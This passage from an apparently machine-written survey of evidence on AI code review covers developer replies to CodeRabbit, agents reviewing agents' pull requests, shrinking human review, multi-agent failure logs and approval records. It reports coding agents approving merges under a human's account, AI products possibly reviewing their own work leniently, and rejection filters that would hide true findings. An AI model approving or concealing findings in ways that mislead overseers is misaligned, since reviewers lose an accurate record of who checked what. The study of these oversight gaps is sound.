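| Agents | dozens, directed by a researcher | 1,000, with one agent as lead |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | about one-seventh of that |

The proof is not in doubt, but the comparison between the runs doesn't isolate the effect of the database. The November agents used a newer model, started with 47 results proved in September, and far outnumbered the earlier team. Any of these differences could explain much of the reduction in time and tokens.

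## Records of use, failure logs and surveys

A company's report covers one pipeline, usually described by the people who built it. Public repositories, stored agent logs and surveys cover many more teams. But researchers who use these sources cannot control who reviews which change, and they rarely know which changes contained bugs.

### Developers' replies to CodeRabbit

CodeRabbit is an AI reviewer that comments on specific lines of a pull request. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, collected 31,073 of its comments from 239 open-source projects, each with a developer's reply. Developers accepted 36.4% of these comments, by changing the code or opening a ticket for later. Another 7.3% started a discussion between people, and developers rejected the remaining 56.3%, for these reasons:

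| Reason for rejection | Comments | Share of rejections |
|---|---|---|
| The reported problem doesn't exist | 7,570 | 43.3% |
| The developer chose a weaker solution on purpose | 4,141 | 23.7% |
| The developer prefers to write it another way | 3,204 | 18.3% |
| The suggestion goes beyond the pull request's purpose | 1,763 | 10.0% |
| Someone has already fixed or reported the problem | 822 | 4.7% |

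Only the first row, which makes up 24% of all comments in the sample, consists of false findings, and those in the other rows may be true. For example, one developer declined to add error handling because the code was a prototype, without disputing that the errors go unhandled. Rejections of whole pull requests are similarly ambiguous. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributes only 35.7% of rejected agent-written pull requests to clear failures by the agent and finds no visible reason for 33.1%.

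Even the first row relies on what developers said. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.1 classify the replies, and nobody tested the code. If a developer at the online shop had answered the double-charge finding with "the processor rejects duplicates", the reply would count as evidence of a false finding whether or not that was true. The instructions also had GPT-5.1 count a reply as a rejection unless the developer meant to act or tagged another person, even if the reply only asked CodeRabbit a question.

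A larger uncertainty arises because developers replied to about 9% of the 332,693 such comments that CodeRabbit posted in these projects. They may have fixed or ignored the issues raised in the rest. From the counts alone, the rejection rate across all comments could be anywhere from 5% to 96%.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, avoided this problem by checking whether suggested edits ended up in the code. Across 300 projects, developers adopted 16.6% of the suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The low figure for agents suggests that silence often means no change, though the two studies cover different projects and tools. The gap may reflect authority as well as quality, since a human reviewer can often withhold approval until the author complies.

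Lin and colleagues propose training small models to predict which comments developers will reject, so that a pipeline can withhold them. The best model reached an F1 of 76%. If that score measures success at spotting rejections, a filter that always predicted rejection would score 72%, given the overall rejection rate. A trained filter would also learn to hide true findings that developers don't want to hear. More encouragingly, acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month over the 25 months after CodeRabbit's release, and the share of rejections that concerned invalid suggestions fell.

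### Agents reviewing agents' pull requests

Estimates of how often AI reviews AI-written code depend heavily on the sample. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests on public GitHub from the signatures and account names that coding tools leave. An AI reviewed 8.8% of them. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 pull requests, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some pull requests receiving both kinds of review. These AI reviews were almost nonexistent in early 2025 but covered about 80,000 pull requests in the third quarter.

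The share is higher in popular projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from agents, and 16% had some human participation.

For the 23% figure, Duma and colleagues counted pull requests whether or not they merged, and counted comments as well as approvals. They also classed a pull request as unreviewed if a person had approved it without commenting. The figure is therefore not the share that merged on an AI's approval alone. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb couldn't see human reviews at all, so neither study measures how often an AI approval leads to a merge without any human comment.

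In repositories with both human and agent authors, Duma and colleagues found that people took part in agent-written pull requests about as rarely as in human-written ones (30.1% and 30.8%). Their comments differed more. About 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Counting every human comment as a review would therefore exaggerate how much people evaluate agents' work.

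Differences between developers can look like effects of AI authorship. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in repositories for AI research and development, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users of AI accounted for it.

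Account names can also mislead. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that a maintainer's account had commented on 220 of 283 agent-written pull requests in the crewAI project, each time opening with a statement that a crew of AI agents had done the review. In 162 cases it was the only comment from anyone but the author. A researcher who sorted reviewers by account would count all of these as human reviews.

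Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also compared how much each product commented on its own pull requests and on others. Three of four products wrote 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on their own work, whereas one would expect fewer if they reviewed it leniently. But a few pull requests with many comments produced most of the gap, and the researchers didn't match changes by size or language. The same product can also run several models, so these figures are weak evidence about whether a model reviews its own work leniently.

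### Changes in human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests eventually grew to 3.1 times their earlier volume while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

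| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Silent approvals rose from about 56% of human-reviewed pull requests to about 70%. Late in the period, the company began letting AI reviewers approve some changes automatically.

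The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed roughly flat, whereas the Claude Code team reported a fall. After an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They can't rule out slower damage, because neither measure captures unnoticed bugs or code that has become harder to maintain.

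Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, compared 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects before and after AI reviewers arrived. The time to a decision per thousand changed lines fell by 4.5 days, from 10.4, in projects that moved rapidly to agent reviewers, and by 2.5 days, from 8.5, in projects that adopted AI gradually.

To measure quality, the researchers counted "review smells", which are warning signs in the process, such as a very large change or a missing description. These became more common in projects that had adopted simpler AI reviewers early and heavily. The increase came mainly from Review Buddies, a smell recorded when one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A bot that reviews every change meets that definition. Relying on one reviewer is risky if that reviewer has blind spots, but the measure doesn't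 show that more bugs got through. Another smell is having no reviewer, but an AI counts as one, so a project could improve its score by replacing all its human reviewers with a bot.

### Failure logs

Logs of multi-agent runs contain the messages that agents exchanged, so researchers can look for the point where a finding got lost. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) had experts read such logs and sort recurring problems into a taxonomy called MAST. A language model then applied the labels to more logs. MAST has fourteen failure modes in three groups: faults in how the agents' tasks and roles are specified, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result. The second group includes withholding information and ignoring another agent's input.

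Each label is a yes or a no, and several can be yes for the same run. A log labelled for both ignored input and weak verification doesn't show which caused the failure, or whether the task would have succeeded if the agent had acted on the input.

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether knowing a group's topology makes it easier to assign these labels. Their system, MAScope, works as follows:

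1. A model reads the log and lists relations between agents, such as one agent controlling another or giving it feedback, and cites the messages that support each relation.
2. A program discards relations that the cited messages don't support.
3. A model and a set of rules use the remaining relations to classify the topology as layered, centralized, decentralized or a shared message pool.
4. A second model reads the log together with the topology, a description of its typical failures and their past frequencies, and answers yes or no for each failure mode.

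The system identified the topology correctly in 93.8% of 851 logs from existing frameworks. On 408 logs from a single framework, where the log format did not reveal the topology, it was correct 76.5% of the time. The next table shows how well it then diagnosed failures in the 851 logs, measured by average F1 across the fourteen modes.

| Diagnosing model | Log only | Log and correct topology |
|---|---|---|
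| gpt-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |

The smaller model scored 0.346 when it had to use the topology the system had inferred. Topology therefore helped this model a great deal, but even the best score is low, so a team would still need a person to read the log before changing its pipeline.

Liu and colleagues also found that withheld and ignored information was more common than expected in layered groups, as was failed verification in centralized ones. But all the layered logs came from the framework ChatDev, the centralized ones from Magentic, and the shared pools from MetaGPT, so the differences could come from the frameworks' prompts or tasks rather than from how the groups were organized.

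The same problem could affect the diagnosis scores, because the model may learn what usually goes wrong in a framework from the past frequencies supplied with each topology. A separate set of logs with deliberately inserted faults gave mixed evidence. The gain for gpt-mini was much smaller there, from 0.304 to 0.321, but the gain for gpt-5.4 was slightly larger, from 0.320 to 0.356.

### One developer's log

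A log can mislead even if every entry is accurate. In the log paddo examined, 29 of 51 second-model reviews found serious bugs. But those 51 were the reviews, out of 597, that paddo could match to an earlier Claude review of the same change, and the 44 serious bugs they found were in only about ten changes.

There was no limit on review rounds, so a change with bugs could go back for review many times, and each new find counted as another success. Suppose nine sound changes each get one second review, while one buggy change gets twelve, each of which finds another serious bug. Then 12 of 21 reviews, or 57%, find a serious bug, the same rate as in paddo's log, although only one change in ten had any. By paddo's account, some of the later bugs may also have come from fixes made in earlier rounds. The log illustrates that a second model can find bugs after Claude has approved a change, but other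 teams can't use its rate to estimate their own. A usable estimate would require picking changes at random in advance and counting each one once.

### The LeadDev survey

Surveys can capture review habits that leave no public record. Kerner (2026), in the technology news site VentureBeat, describes LeadDev's survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. Only 14% said theirs have clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

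In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, so the 47% figure doesn't mean that people have stopped reviewing. But 58% said they understand a change's intent and not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. "Manual review" can therefore mean anything from reading the code closely to checking the test results.

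CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI review and so benefits from a finding that review has become a bottleneck, as 45% of respondents said. The percentages are shares of respondents, not of organisations or pull requests. The phrase "those agents" could mean either a fresh session of the same product or the session that wrote the code. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, so few had much data on how well their reviews work.

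### Approval records and rubber-stamping

To tell from records like these whether an approval was a rubber stamp, a researcher would need to know what the reviewer examined or ran, which version it was, and who made the decision. GitHub stores the version, the time and the account.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows that the account on an approval does not always reveal who gave it. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup that was preparing for a security audit. From 3 to 16 October 2026, the company made 263 merges into the main version of its code, excluding automatic dependency updates. All of them had a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's, but in 71 (27%) the only approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account.

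Some of those 71 approvals passed on a decision that Manji had made, while Manji left others to agents told to review the code critically. Nobody recorded which were which. If an agent examined the code and could have refused, its approval involved a real check, although the record wrongly suggests that a person did the checking. Manji notes that GitHub's Copilot reviewer can now submit approvals that count toward a project's required number, which GitHub's rules previously did not allow, but those approvals appear under Copilot's name.

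Approvals can also conceal findings. One engineer at Bashi AI approved two agent-written changes on condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. The engineer had found the problem, so this was not rubber-stamping.

A high approval rate also doesn't show whether reviewers are checking anything. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty. A careful reviewer who rejects exactly those 50 approves 95% of the changes, but so does a careless one who rejects 50 at random and lets through about 47 of the faulty ones. Approvals given very quickly or without comment are worth a closer look, but they prove little by themselves, since a reviewer can read a small change carefully and have nothing to say.

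A team could tell the two reviewers apart by submitting changes with known faults and counting how many each approves. It could also record what reviewers run. Both engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automatic check had passed.
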